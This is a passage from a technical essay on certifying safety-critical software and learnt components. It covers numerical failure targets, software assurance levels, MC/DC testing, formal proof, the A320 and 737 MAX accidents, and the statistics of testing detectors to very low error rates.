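The two scales differ by a factor of 10,000, which is close to the 8,760 hours in a year. Suppose the burner's shutdown function develops hidden faults at a rate of 5 × 10<sup>-8</sup> per hour and a technician tests it once a year. On average, a fault will have been present for half a year when the technician finds it. The probability that the function is out of order when the flame goes out is therefore about 5 × 10<sup>-8</sup> × 4,380 = 0.0002. The hourly rate and this probability both fall within SIL 3.

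Averages per hour can mislead when a function matters only briefly. A fault in a landing system is dangerous for a few minutes, and averaging its probability over a ten-hour flight would make the system look ten times as safe as on a one-hour flight. In such cases the FAA applies the limit to each flight as if it lasted one hour.

The EU's criterion for automated driving can be expressed in all three units. At an average speed of 30 miles per hour, 10<sup>-7</sup> fatalities per hour is

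$$\frac{10^{-7}}{30}\approx 3.3\times 10^{-9}\ \text{per mile},$$

or one death in 300 million miles. At 60 miles per hour, the same criterion would mean one death in 600 million miles. American roads had roughly one death per 80 million vehicle miles in 2023, so the criterion is demanding at either speed.

To get a figure per demand, we have to choose a demand. Suppose a person steps in front of the car once every 100 hours, one in ten of the people it fails to notice would die, and no other hazard uses up any of the permitted risk. The car may then fail to notice a fraction *p* of these people, where

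$$10^{-2}\times p\times 0.1=10^{-7},\quad\text{so}\quad p=10^{-4}$$

This is one person in 10,000. In busy streets, where people might step out once an hour, it would be one in a million.

### Software has a level of rigour instead

Most of the figures in the table cover hardware or a whole function, and none is a failure rate for software alone. The calculations behind them usually leave software out. Pai notes that, under recommended aviation practice, a fault tree excludes errors in conventional software. A calculated rate of 10<sup>-9</sup> therefore means that hardware failures will cause a catastrophe at that rate if the software contains no relevant error.

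Regulators deal with software mistakes separately. The FAA explains that engineers traditionally found design errors by testing a system exhaustively and inspecting it directly, which still works for simple systems. A complex system has too many states to test, so its developers use development assurance, a disciplined process for preventing, finding and correcting mistakes. The severity of the possible failure determines how rigorous the process must be.

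DO-178C, the aviation industry's guideline for software, has five development assurance levels, based on how severe the effects of a software failure could be: catastrophic (A), hazardous (B), major (C), minor (D) or no effect on safety (E). Level A has 71 objectives, B has 69, C has 62, D has 26 and E has none. The objectives include checking that the requirements are accurate and that tests cover them. At the higher levels, someone other than the author has to check more of the work.

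There is no accepted way to convert a level into a failure rate. Levels A and B differ by only two objectives, but the permitted probabilities of the failures they cover, catastrophic and hazardous respectively, differ by a factor of 100. The levels are based on the reasonable belief that more careful work leaves fewer mistakes, and aviation's safety record is consistent with that belief.

IEC 61508 has a similar concept called systematic capability, graded from SC 1 to SC 4. The grade measures confidence that a component is sufficiently free of systematic faults for the corresponding SIL, provided the installer follows the manufacturer's safety manual. An SC 2 controller cannot perform a SIL 3 function by itself, even if its hardware almost never fails. Two sufficiently independent SC 2 controllers can count as SC 3 if a systematic fault in only one of them cannot defeat the function, but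 adding more controllers does not raise the grade further.

### Why a learnt component might get a number

Even a deterministic program can have a failure rate, because its inputs vary. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, work out what a safety target would demand of each input. If *P* is the permitted probability of failure during a mission of *t* hours and the program processes *K* inputs per hour, the permitted probability of failure per input is

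$$p=\frac{-\ln(1-P)}{Kt}$$

For a ten-hour mission with a failure limit of 10<sup>-9</sup> and ten inputs per second, the allowed probability of failure per input, *p*, is 2.78 × 10<sup>-15</sup>, or one failure in about 360 trillion inputs. This assumes that every input is equally likely to cause a failure. Butler and Finelli object to such targets mainly because nobody can run enough tests to confirm them, and learnt components have the same problem.

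Pai nevertheless expects regulators to give learnt components both a development assurance level and a numerical target. He again reasons that a model's errors have a long-run frequency, which a requirement can limit. Some regulatory publications have already proposed linking assurance levels to numerical targets.

I find this persuasive mainly for a practical reason.

Developers of conventional software correct the errors they find, so a known error rate normally means the work is unfinished. The developers of a person detector cannot correct its misses one by one, because retraining it on the missed images can introduce errors elsewhere. They have to release it with a known miss rate, which the engineers designing the system around it need for their calculations.

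Pai's example is a camera system that looks for no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis and warns the crew about them. Pilots also watch for the signs, so a failed warning counts as minor, with a target of 10<sup>-3</sup> per flight hour. An earlier fault tree allotted 4 × 10<sup>-4</sup> per flight to missed signs. Pai halves this to 2 × 10<sup>-4</sup> per sign because an aircraft passes two such signs per flight on average. The component examines twelve images of each sign, and Pai calculates that it could meet the target while missing the sign in 10% of images, if the misses are independent.

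The target is this lenient only because the pilots are the main safeguard. If the detector alone had to prevent a catastrophe, the calculation would start from 10<sup>-9</sup> per flight hour, a million times stricter.

### Comparison with a careful driver

The United Nations rules on automated driving, adopted in June 2026, instead require an automated system to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver, according to UN News. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the January draft also required freedom from "unreasonable safety risk" and specified a driver who is careful as well as competent. Similarly, the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers.

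The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* that the UN draft does not prescribe a single performance metric. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told a UN session in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. This lets manufacturers choose measures that suit their vehicles, but makes their claims harder to compare.

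Crash statistics include drivers who are drunk, exhausted or reckless, so they do not directly provide the benchmark. Suppose such drivers cause half of all deaths but drive a tenth of the miles. The remaining drivers then have 0.5 ÷ 0.9 = 56% of the average death rate per mile, and an automated car that matched the average would cause 1.8 times as many deaths per mile as they do.

Comparing totals can also hide weaknesses. An automated car never drives drunk, so it could have a better overall record than careful drivers and still hit pedestrians that almost any of those drivers would have seen. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the test compares all driving together or each kind of situation separately.

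### Sensitivity and specificity in medicine

Regulators usually judge diagnostic software by its sensitivity, the share of people with a disease who test positive, and its specificity, the share of people without the disease who test negative. The required thresholds depend on the disease and the available alternatives. IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, had to exceed 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity in the trial before its US authorisation in 2018. It achieved 87.2% and 90.7%.

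If 100 out of 1,000 patients have the disease, software with these results misses about 13 of them and wrongly refers about 84 of the others to a specialist. A miss rate of 12.8% per demand would be too high even for SIL 1. It can be acceptable here because the disease usually develops slowly, a later examination may catch what the first one missed, and many people with diabetes would otherwise not have their eyes examined. If a safety system misses a person in front of a moving robot arm, the arm can injure them before there is a second chance to detect them.

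### A proposed number for AI in cars

Carmakers may eventually get a numerical target for AI itself. CRI's *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026) reported in September that China's standards administration had approved the start of an international project on AI safety in cars, led by Chinese and American experts. Li Bo, a lead researcher at China's automotive standards institute, cited a maximum failure rate of one incident per 10,000 operating hours for automated driving. Developers would divide this rate among the AI subsystems that handle different situations. An equal split among ten subsystems, for example, would allow each one incident per 100,000 hours.

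One incident per 10,000 hours is 10<sup>-4</sup> per hour, ten times the highest rate SIL 1 permits. It is also 1,000 times the EU's indicative fatality rate, so a car at Li's limit could meet the EU criterion only if it caused no more than one death per 1,000 incidents. The strictness of the limit depends on what counts as an incident, which Li did not define. It could be difficult to meet if every unnecessary hard stop counted, but far weaker than the targets carmakers already apply to their hardware if only dangerous failures did.

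## How is rule-based safety logic verified, and what does that leave unproven?

To verify conventional safety software, developers must show that it meets its written requirements and does nothing else. The evidence runs from hazard analysis through requirements, code and tests, and sometimes includes a mathematical proof. The development assurance level or SIL determines how much of this work is compulsory.

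### From a hazard to a line of code

Suppose the owner of the robot cell adds a gate in the fence and a stop button. In the hazard analysis, engineers list the ways the arm could hurt someone, such as by moving while a person is inside. They turn this hazard into a requirement that the arm may run only if the gate is closed, the light curtain is clear and nobody is pressing the stop button. They then write more detailed requirements, such as how quickly the arm must stop, and programmers write code to meet them.

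Developers number each requirement and keep records that link it to the hazard behind it, the code that implements it and the tests that check it. An assessor can follow these links forwards to find requirements that nobody implemented, and backwards to find code that no requirement calls for. Some of this code is there for a good reason. For example, a programmer might make the code ignore beam interruptions shorter than five milliseconds because electrical noise can cause them. Aviation guidelines call such a decision a derived requirement, and developers have to write it down and test it like any other requirement.

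Reviewers also read the requirements, design and code. The National Academies note that an error costs far more to fix late in the process than during requirements analysis. Reviewers can also question the requirements themselves, which tests derived from those requirements cannot check.

With a learnt component, requirements can be traced only as far as the trained network. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on draft aviation guidelines for machine learning, describes the low-level design that training produces as "not directly traceable to functional needs". Nobody can point to the numbers in a network that recognise a crouching worker in the way that a programmer can point to the line of code that checks the light curtain.

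### Eight combinations and four tests

The rule for the arm has three conditions, so there are eight combinations.

| Gate closed | Curtain clear | Stop not pressed | Arm may run | In the four-test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | ✓ |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | ✓ |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | ✓ |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | ✓ |
| Yes | No | No | No | |
| No | Yes | No | No | |
| No | No | Yes | No | |
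| No | No | No | No | |

The four ticked tests satisfy modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires evidence that each condition can change the outcome by itself. In the first test, the arm may run. Each of the other three changes one condition, which means the arm must stop.

MC/DC is one of several measures of structural coverage, which is the share of the code's structure that the tests exercise. Statement coverage requires the tests to execute every statement at least once. Decision coverage requires every decision to come out both true and false, which two tests could achieve for a single decision. Aviation guidelines require statement coverage at levels A to C, decision coverage at A and B, and MC/DC only at level A.

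A decision with *n* independent conditions has 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations, but MC/DC usually needs only about *n* + 1 tests. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) reports on roughly 20,000 logical expressions in the level A software of five pieces of airliner equipment. More than 80% had a single condition, but two had at least 36. Trying every combination of 36 conditions would take about 22 years at 100 tests per second, whereas MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests.

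Running only these four tests instead of all eight can miss a mistake. For example, a programmer might mistakenly tell the arm to run if the gate is closed and the signals "curtain clear" and "stop not pressed" are *equal*. All four tests would still give the right result and satisfy MC/DC for the faulty code. But if someone walks through the curtain while a colleague presses stop and the gate is closed, both signals are false and therefore equal, so the arm keeps running. Testing all eight combinations would expose the mistake. NASA's software engineering handbook recommends MC/DC when testing every combination is impractical.

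Coverage measures how thorough the tests are, but the tests should come from the requirements. If testers took the expected results from the faulty code, they would record "arm runs" as correct. They would also miss any requirement the programmer had forgotten, since there would be no code to test. When requirements-based tests leave some code unexecuted, the developers have to find out whether a test or a requirement is missing, or whether the code shouldn't be there.

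Some small programs can be tested on every possible input. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a test system at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory that ran 320 tests per second on each processor core. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags has about 134 million possible inputs, which 32 cores could test in less than four hours. The tests need an independent source of correct answers, and Ashmore's team used an executable version of the formal specification.

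If a program has a memory, passing a test on one input does not guarantee that it will handle the same input correctly later. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, give the example of a counter that returns to zero after reaching 65,535 and makes the program fail. The program could work correctly 65,535 times in a row and then fail on an input that it had handled before.

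A camera's detector can't be tested on every possible image, since there are 256<sup>150,528</sup> possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. Structural coverage doesn't help much either, because the code that runs a typical network multiplies and adds in the same order for every image. Tests on a few photographs can therefore exercise nearly all of the code but reveal almost nothing about which people the detector misses.

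### Analysis, model checking and proof

Static analysis tools examine code without running it. Hayhurst and colleagues use an example in which a program divides *z* by *x* if *x* is greater than 1 and *y* is 0. Suppose the programmer types "or" instead of "and". A test with *x* = 2 and *y* = 0 executes the division and gives the right answer in both versions, so statement coverage does not reveal the mistake. A static analyser would warn that the "or" version can divide by zero, because when *y* is 0 the division runs even if *x* is 0. Such tools are good at finding operations that are wrong in any program, but they cannot detect that a robot arm fails to stop when someone opens a gate unless an engineer has specified that it should.

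A model checker explores every state that a model of the system can reach and looks for violations of a stated property. The light curtain needs this check because its reset button makes its behaviour depend on past events as well as current inputs. Suppose the logic restarts the arm whenever the beams are clear and the reset button is down. The engineers want the arm to stay still after an interruption until someone presses reset again. A model checker would find a sequence that violates this property, in which a worker tapes the button down, someone walks through the curtain, and the arm starts when the beams clear behind them. The engineers can fix the logic by requiring someone to release the button and press it again before the arm restarts.

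The number of states grows quickly with the number of variables. Forty yes-or-no variables can produce more than a trillion states, so engineers often check a simplified model of the program. The result applies to the real program only if the model keeps everything that affects the property being checked.

Mathematical proof can cover unlimited numbers of inputs and steps. A common method is to find an invariant, a statement that is true when the program starts and that every step preserves, so it stays true however long the program runs. If engineers tried to prove that the counter in Daniels and Tudor's example always increases, the proof would fail at the step from 65,535 to 0, and no one would need to run the program that many times to find the problem.

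A proof about source code also depends on the tools that turn the code into a running program. According to Hayhurst and colleagues, tests that execute every statement of the source code may execute 75% or less of the machine instructions the compiler generates from it. Researchers have addressed this by proving a compiler correct. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the work on CompCert, a verified C compiler, at about three person-years. Other projects have to trust an unproved tool. Lean (2026), a talk from the project behind the Lean proof language, gives the example of privacy software used at Amazon, where engineers have to trust the program that extracts the working code from the verified version.

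### The driverless trains of Paris

Line 14 of the Paris Metro has run without drivers since it opened in 1998. Its developers built the safety-critical part of the train control software using the B method, in which engineers prove software correct as they build it.

The engineers first translate the requirements into an abstract mathematical model with invariants. A simple invariant might be that the point where a train must stop always lies short of the train ahead. They then add detail in stages until the model contains only operations that a computer can carry out. At each stage, a tool generates proof obligations, small theorems that together establish that every operation preserves the invariants and that the detailed version does nothing the abstract one forbids. The tool proves most of them automatically, and people guide it through the rest. Finally, a translator turns the detailed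 model into program code.

For Line 14, the developers wrote about 110,000 lines of B and translated them into 86,000 lines of Ada. They proved that the detailed model conformed to the abstract one. They still had to test whether the abstract model described what the railway needed, and whether the software worked with the trains and trackside equipment. They ran functional tests, integration tests and trials on the line, and reported that none revealed a bug in the proved software.

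CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) reports that the software was still in service after more than 25 years. CLEARSY sells the tool, so it has an interest in reporting success, but the record is impressive. It is evidence for the specification as well as the proof, because a serious omission from the specification would have had many chances to appear in daily service.

Writing the specification can take more effort than the proof. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a post on a system safety mailing list, lists the effort spent on a later project, New York's Canarsie Line. Formalising the requirements took 28 person-months, while refining them into code, completing the proofs by hand and functional testing took nine person-months each. In another project, the tool generated 43,610 proof obligations, and only 3.3% needed human help, which took 4.6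 person-months.

### An aircraft that did not count as landed

A proof shows that software conforms to its specification, but not that the specification is safe. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw after its software delayed the braking as specified.

A jet has three main ways to slow down after landing. Spoilers rise from the wings to reduce the wings' lift, thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards, and brakes act on the wheels. Spoilers or reversers that deployed fully in flight could cause a crash, so the A320's logic first had to check that the aircraft was on the ground. The spoilers could deploy if each main landing gear leg was compressed by a load of at least 6,300 kilograms, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers required both legs to be compressed, and the wheel brakes required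 the wheels to be turning fast enough.

The crew expected a crosswind and landed with the right wing low. They were flying about 20 knots faster than normal landing speed because they had been warned of wind shear, and they had a strong tailwind. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. For the next nine seconds, the wings carried so much of the aircraft's weight that the left leg did not register as compressed, and the wheels did not meet the speed condition on the wet surface. The spoilers would have put more weight on the wheels, but they could not deploy until there was enough weight on the wheels. When the left leg registered as compressed, 1,275 metres of runway remained. The wheel brakes began to work about four seconds later. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died.

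Investigators attributed the accident mainly to the crew, who could have broken off the landing and tried again. They also listed the braking logic as a factor, because the pilots could not override it.

More testing of the code against its requirements would not have helped. To satisfy MC/DC for the spoiler rule, testers have to try the case that occurred in Warsaw, in which one leg is compressed, the other is not, and the wheel speeds do not meet the alternative condition. The expected result would have been that the spoilers stay down, so the software would have passed.

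### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

In the Boeing 737 MAX, the mistake came earlier, in the hazard analysis. The aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added a rule-based function called MCAS. When the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the wings met the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It took the angle from a single sensor.

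On 29 October 2018, the sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. All 189 people on board died, according to the ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. Less than five months later, another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia after an angle sensor failed. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* records 157 deaths.

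In its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on the first crash, Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT) found that Boeing had classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". Boeing based this classification on assumptions about how pilots would respond, which agreed with industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong. The pilots were dealing with several alarms at once, and their manuals did not mention MCAS. The evening before, a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault and, with help from a third pilot in the cockpit, landed safely after switching off the electric stabiliser control.

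KNKT concluded that the reliance on one sensor "met all certification requirements". The FAA's single-failure rule would have prohibited that design if its failure had been classified as catastrophic. A correct proof that MCAS responded properly to its sensor would not have saved anyone.

Ordinary verification also missed an error. The aircraft's description included a warning for disagreement between its two angle-of-attack sensors, but the software did not display it on the Lion Air aircraft, and neither Boeing nor the FAA noticed during certification. Tracing the warning to a test on this version of the aircraft should have exposed the error. The warning could have helped mechanics find the bad sensor after the flight before the crash.

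Boeing's correction changed what MCAS was supposed to do. The new version compares the readings from both sensors and does not activate if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It also acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, so it cannot keep pushing the nose down.

### Proofs written by AI

Proof has long been rare because it takes so much work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* estimates that the verification of seL4, a small operating system core, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, observed that industrial engineers seldom used such methods, even for aircraft and medical devices, and predicted that AI would make them common.

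AI can now write many of these proofs. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes a system that combines a language model with conventional proof tools and proves up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4. A mistaken step does little harm, because a proof checker rejects it and the system can try another. But people had already written the theorems, so the system did not have to specify what seL4 should do.

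Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports an even larger saving. AI translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from one proof language to another, with machine-checked evidence that the translations were correct. This took about two person-days, compared with the company's estimate of 2.75 person-years by hand. The task suits AI unusually well because a correct translation has the same meaning as the original, so the developers could define correctness once for all the statements.

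Cryptography also has precise specifications, since a published standard usually defines the correct output for every input. Microsoft is rewriting its main cryptographic library in Rust, and a tool translates the engineers' code into Lean for verification. In the Lean talk, Son Ho of Microsoft is quoted as saying, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." This is not yet typical. In a thesis from May, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) states that verified code is still too expensive for most production software.

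Most safety functions have no published standard that defines every output, so someone has to write the specification, and AI can help with this too. In *Proofs Promptly*, Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues had AI agents infer a specification from unverified code while translating it into a formal language. But a mistake in the code can then become part of the specification. For example, an agent could infer from the faulty robot program that the arm should run whenever the gate is closed and the other two signals are equal, and then prove that the program does exactly this.

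An engineer who read that specification might well notice the mistake, since a specification is often much shorter than the code. Proofs that take less effort also let engineers check many more properties. A check that the arm never runs while someone is pressing stop would fail immediately on the faulty program. For the A320, engineers could have checked whether the spoilers always deploy within two seconds of the first wheels touching the runway, and they would have found that they don't. But someone had to think of that question, and then decide how much risk of deployment in flight to accept in return for earlier braking.

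## Can testing show that a model's error rate is low enough?

Nobody can write a full specification for a person detector, so developers can't prove one correct and mostly rely on testing. They run the detector on examples with known answers and count its mistakes. A few thousand examples can be enough for a modest error-rate target, but the strictest targets would take hundreds of thousands of years of testing.

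### How many tests without a failure?

Suppose a component fails on each demand with the same probability *p*, and one demand has no influence on the next. It gets through *n* demands without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If it has just done so, a large *p* is hard to believe. Statisticians take as the 95% upper limit the value of *p* that would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

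$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\quad\text{so}\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If 300 people walk into the robot cell and the detector finds them all, the 95% limit on its miss rate is 3/300, or 1%. For a 99% limit, the 3 becomes 4.6. The Munich test set contained 7,532 labelled people. Even if the detector had found all of them, the 95% limit would have been about 1 in 2,500, and somewhat higher once we account for the fact that people in the same image are not independent examples.

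The same rule works for failures per hour.

| Target per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% | Failure-free hours for 99% | 95% test on one unit | 95% test on 1,000 units |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10<sup>-4</sup> | 30,000 | 46,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 10<sup>-7</sup> | 30 million | 46 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10<sup>-9</sup> | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

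In the last column, 1,000 units running for 30 hours each count as one unit running for 3.4 years. Daniels and Tudor object that a short run gives no confidence in a longer one. For example, a 30-hour run cannot reveal a counter that overflows after a week.

A learnt component will usually make some mistakes during the test, but it can still pass. Pai's detector for no-entry signs could miss 10% of images and still meet its target. If it missed 80 out of 1,000 independent images, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate would be just under 10%, which would be enough to show that it met the target.

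### A million years on one unit

In 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test an example system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must not exceed 10<sup>-9</sup>. That is 10<sup>-10</sup> per hour, ten times stricter than aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition. A system that just met the target would run for an average of 10<sup>10</sup> hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing ten units at once would reduce this to 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 would reduce it to 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that developers can rarely test more than ten. A single failure is also too few to estimate the failure rate well.

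Fixing bugs as they are found may not shorten testing enough to make it practical. A reliability growth model fits a curve to the failure rates of successive versions to predict the latest version's rate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. On a logarithmic scale, the points lie roughly on a straight line, which would reach the required 2.78 × 10<sup>-15</sup> per input after 23 fixes. But each bug is rarer than the last, and the 23rd would show up about once in 10<sup>14</sup> inputs, which would take 340,000 years at ten inputs per second. The last bug in each of the other five programs would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find.

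Even these figures hold only if the straight line continues for another eleven orders of magnitude beyond the data. There is less reason to expect this of a learnt component, because retraining can change its behaviour everywhere instead of removing one known mistake.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini came to a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They thought developers who achieved such reliability would not know it until the product had seen "a very great deal of operational use". Daniels and Tudor quote this passage and reply that aviation has now had nearly 30 years of such use. In that time, nobody has attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software that was developed under aviation's guidelines but failed to implement its requirements. *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call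 it)*, a 2015 mailing-list post, estimates from accident statistics that critical computers on aircraft like the A320 have achieved about 10<sup>-8</sup> failures per hour, but says it is doubtful that a manufacturer could show this before certification.

The aviation record supports a way of developing software from written requirements. It says little about a detector that developers produce by training.

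### Speeding up the clock

Test time also depends on how often a system receives an input in service. Let *K* be the number of inputs per hour, *t* the length of the mission in hours, *P* the permitted probability of failure and *R* the time it takes to test one input. Butler and Finelli calculate that the first failure of a system that just meets its target will take, on average,

$$D\approx\frac{RKt}{P}$$

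If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with ten inputs per second still needs 1.14 million years of testing. A system with one input per hour needs 32 years, and one with a single input per day needs 1.3 years. But systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one, and something also has to check every answer.

Simulation saves the most testing time for safety functions that rarely act. The gas burner's shutdown function is allowed to fail on at most 0.2% of demands, so if it responded correctly to all of 1,500 simulated flame failures, the result would support that target at 95% confidence. The test would take 25 hours at one minute per simulated failure, whereas the real burner would take 3,000 years to lose its flame 1,500 times.

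*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a nuclear operator's plan to test a reactor's main shutdown system, which used software and had a target of one failure in 1,000 demands. The target was this modest because the reactor had other defences, including a simple second system without software. The operator planned to run 5,000 realistic demands on its own simulator. About 4,600 without a failure are enough for 99% confidence that the system meets the target. The regulator still based the licence on other arguments.

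If the system fails during such a test, its developers will fix the fault. But if they could then repeat the same test as often as they liked, any system would eventually pass by luck. Littlewood and Wright therefore take the earlier failure into account when setting the length of the next test. A failure on the 1,000th demand raises it to 5,635 demands, and a failure on the first demand raises it to 6,634. Their calculation assumes that the fix introduces no new fault.

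For a camera, the simulator has to draw the images. If the real camera takes ten images per second and the simulator draws 10,000, testing for an error rate of 10<sup>-9</sup> per hour takes 342 years instead of 342,000. The simulator also records where it places each person, so nobody has to label the images. But the detector might find every drawn person and still miss a real worker in a reflective jacket that the simulator draws badly. The National Academies call the difference between simulated and real data sim-to-real shift. They accept that developers often need simulations anyway, because some dangerous situations are too rare to record.

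### Can years of service replace a test?

Many developers would rather count the hours that customers have already used the software. Annex D of IEC 61508-7 gives guidance on such "proven in use" software. For functions that act on demand, it calls for 300 failure-free demands at SIL 1, 3,000 at SIL 2, 30,000 at SIL 3 and 300,000 at SIL 4, all for 95% confidence. For continuous functions, the figures range from 3 million hours at SIL 1 to 3 billion at SIL 4. These figures come from applying the 3/*n* rule at the strict end of each SIL's band.

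Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, call the annex "sparse and sometimes misleading". In their example, a customer has records of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to use it in a SIL 3 function. The calculation is valid only if future inputs follow the same distribution as past ones, somebody noticed every failure, and the software's response does not depend on earlier inputs. An operating system fails the last condition because it keeps state from earlier inputs. The only way around this is to treat everything it receives between start-up and shutdown, in order and with its timing, as one input. Such a sequence rarely recurs, so past runs give little information about future ones.

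Conditions that nobody thought to record can matter too. The same paper describes software whose developer said it did not depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended.

Daniels and Tudor go further and call the statistical model itself flawed. One of their examples is a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without failure, through 28 February 2020, and fail the next day. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that their examples violate the model's conditions. Littlewood and Strigini also object, in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*. Ladkin is right about the mathematics, since the failure-free record contained no leap day and so did not represent future inputs. But the engineers would have noticed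 this only if they had suspected that leap days mattered. Daniels and Tudor are right that such dependencies are hard to find, and an AI model that processes camera images has far more of them.

A 2022 mailing-list post, *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, reported "pretty much universal agreement" that Annex D was not enough, but a lot of disagreement about what to add. According to IEC (2026), the third edition revises the annex with new wording, explanations and examples. Voting on it closed on 13 November 2026.

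The same problem arises for cars, where testing is measured in miles. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND, uses the American death rate at the time, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Large robotaxi fleets have since made such distances achievable, but only by carrying passengers before the evidence was complete.

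### Adding what developers already know

Bayesian methods combine test results with earlier evidence. An assessor starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it as results come in. If there is no earlier evidence, Littlewood and Wright use a uniform prior, in which all failure rates from 0 to 1 are equally likely. With this prior, after *n* demands without a failure, the probability that the next *m* also succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). A system that has passed 4,602 demands without a failure therefore has only an even chance of passing the next 4,602 without one.

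Earlier evidence can improve on this. Developers who have proved their software correct may be 90% confident that it contains no relevant fault at all, and Ladkin and Littlewood mention work that combines such confidence with test results. To stay conservative, the assessor assumes the worst about the other 10%. Let *θ* be the confidence that there is no fault, and *q* the failure probability if there is one. After *n* demands without a failure,

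$$\Pr(\text{next demand fails})=\frac{(1-\theta)\,q(1-q)^n}{\theta+(1-\theta)(1-q)^n}$$

A large *q* would almost certainly have caused a failure during the test, and a tiny *q* would rarely cause one afterwards, so the worst value is in between, near 1/*n*. With *θ* = 0.9 and *n* = 4,602, the probability is at most 0.0000085, about 25 times lower than with the uniform prior.

This suits the light curtain's logic, which could be free of faults. It is of little use for the person detector, whose developers know that it makes mistakes. Their *θ* is zero, so the formula reduces to *q* and the test results no longer affect it. They would need other evidence that *q* is small, perhaps from an earlier version in a similar factory, and would have to argue that this evidence still applies.

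### Evidence from shadow mode

A component in shadow mode runs inside the real system and records its answers, but nothing acts on them. This lets developers collect evidence from real use without relying on the component for safety. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose dividing the operational design domain into situations and estimating the component's reliability in each one. They tried the method on a detector for road scenes, using labelled images from a public dataset instead of shadow-mode recordings.

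| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated share found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

Each estimate adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts, which matters only when there are few observations. The overall figure looks precise because it is based on almost 25,000 people, but it doesn't show how badly the detector does in fog. The fog figure is uncertain because it is based on only 22 people, and the true share could plausibly be between 10% and 44%.

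The method assumes that the failure rate is stable within each situation, that the system identifies the situation correctly and that the list of situations is complete. Herd and colleagues tested the second assumption by moving some of the clear-day results into the fog category. Moving even a small share made the detector look noticeably better in fog. The list can become unmanageable, since twenty yes-or-no conditions produce more than a million situations. Because the method never gives old results less weight, the confidence it assigns to its estimates can remain high after the detector's performance has changed.

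Real shadow mode also needs a separate way to find misses, because a detector that overlooks a person records nothing unusual. In the robot cell, the factory can keep using its light curtain to control the arm, run the detector alongside it, and have someone review the images whenever the curtain trips and the detector reports no person. This comparison isn't possible on an open road, which has no light curtain.

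### Certificates for black boxes

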